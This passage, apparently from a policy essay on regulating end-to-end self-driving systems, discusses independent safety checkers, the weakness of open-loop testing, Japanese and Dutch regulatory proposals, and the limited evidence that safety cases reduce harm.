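Dividing a system into separately tested parts can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a taxi hits a pedestrian only if its main software and a separate emergency brake both fail. To show with 95 percent confidence that each fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, engineers need about 3,000 error-free encounters for each. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same encounter is below one in a million. Without the separate brake, engineers would need about three million error-free encounters to show the same for the main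 software alone. Manufacturers of end-to-end systems therefore have a strong reason to run an independent checker alongside them.

Some end-to-end models also output the objects and lanes they have detected, which engineers can inspect. This output alone doesn't establish how a model chose its path, because the model may list a cyclist correctly and still not use that information. Engineers can test whether it does by removing the cyclist from the image and checking whether the path changes.

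Research on driving models also shows that easy tests can be misleading. In open-loop testing, a model plans a path for recorded traffic and scores better the closer it stays to the human driver's path. In 2023 Jiang-Tian Zhai and colleagues gave a simple network only the car's recent movement and a basic command such as "turn left", without any camera images. On a standard collection of recordings called nuScenes, its paths were on average closer to the human driver's than those of leading models that used camera images. In 2024 Zhiqi Li and colleagues traced much of this result to the recordings, about three-quarters of which show simple driving straight ahead.

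A driving model can score well in open-loop tests even if it cannot see the road, so a good open-loop score adds almost nothing to a safety case. Closed-loop testing is better because the model's decisions change what happens next, and a small steering error can grow. But an end-to-end model needs realistic camera images at every moment, so the simulator has to reproduce reflections, rain and faces accurately, as well as the positions of cars. Engineers can check this by recreating real drives in the simulator and measuring how often the model behaves differently than it did on the road.

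Japan's October 2026 paper for the UN's expert group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also lists advantages of end-to-end systems. Because they depend less on detailed maps, it says, they can respond flexibly to traffic and have lower costs. Japan proposed to identify the problems, discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. That order is sensible, though cars with this technology may be on sale in many countries before the rules change.

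The same month, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would regulate a company's processes rather than its models. It would operate alongside the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need test procedures for each AI product.

The Dutch approach avoids having to look inside the model, but it should not replace tests of the car, because a well-run company can still train a model that misjudges motorcycles. Physical tests become more important when nobody can inspect the model's reasoning, and an authority can put a motorcycle in front of an end-to-end car as easily as in front of any other. The management system is best used as evidence that the company would find and correct the errors those tests miss.

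### Whether safety cases reduce harm

There is fairly good evidence that fixed vehicle standards and tests save lives. NHTSA estimated in 2015 that technologies associated with its standards had saved about 613,500 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. That figure measures the effect of the technologies rather than the standards, and makers introduced some of them before any standard required them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that drivers of cars rated good in its main frontal crash test were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Both results concern crash protection rather than how well software drives.

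There is very little evidence that safety cases work. Leveson observed in 2011 that most papers about them gave opinions or advice on how to write one, with no data on whether they worked. The best-known success story is the British offshore oil industry, which had to adopt them after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. No platform disaster on that scale has happened in British waters since the rules took effect in 1993. But if such disasters happened once every 25 years on average without safety cases, there would still be about a one in four chance of going 33 years without one (e^(−33/25)). The industry also changed its equipment and working practices in that time.

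In healthcare, Elisa Liberati and colleagues (2024) studied the first documented attempt to write safety cases for clinical pathways, the sequences of care that patients follow. They examined 13 safety cases from British clinical teams and conducted 143 interviews. Writing the cases uncovered hazards that staff had not noticed, but it took scarce time and skill, and neither the staff nor even the hospital's board had the power to fix some of the hazards. The study did not measure whether fewer patients came to harm.

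No study appears to have shown that requiring a safety case reduces crashes by driverless cars or deaths from sepsis. Comparing companies with and without safety cases would not show whether the requirement works, because careful companies are more likely both to write one and to build a safe car. Hospitals could run a fairer test. Twenty hospitals that already use the same sepsis alert could prepare safety cases in a random order over two years, while researchers compare how often sepsis is treated late at those that have finished and those still waiting.
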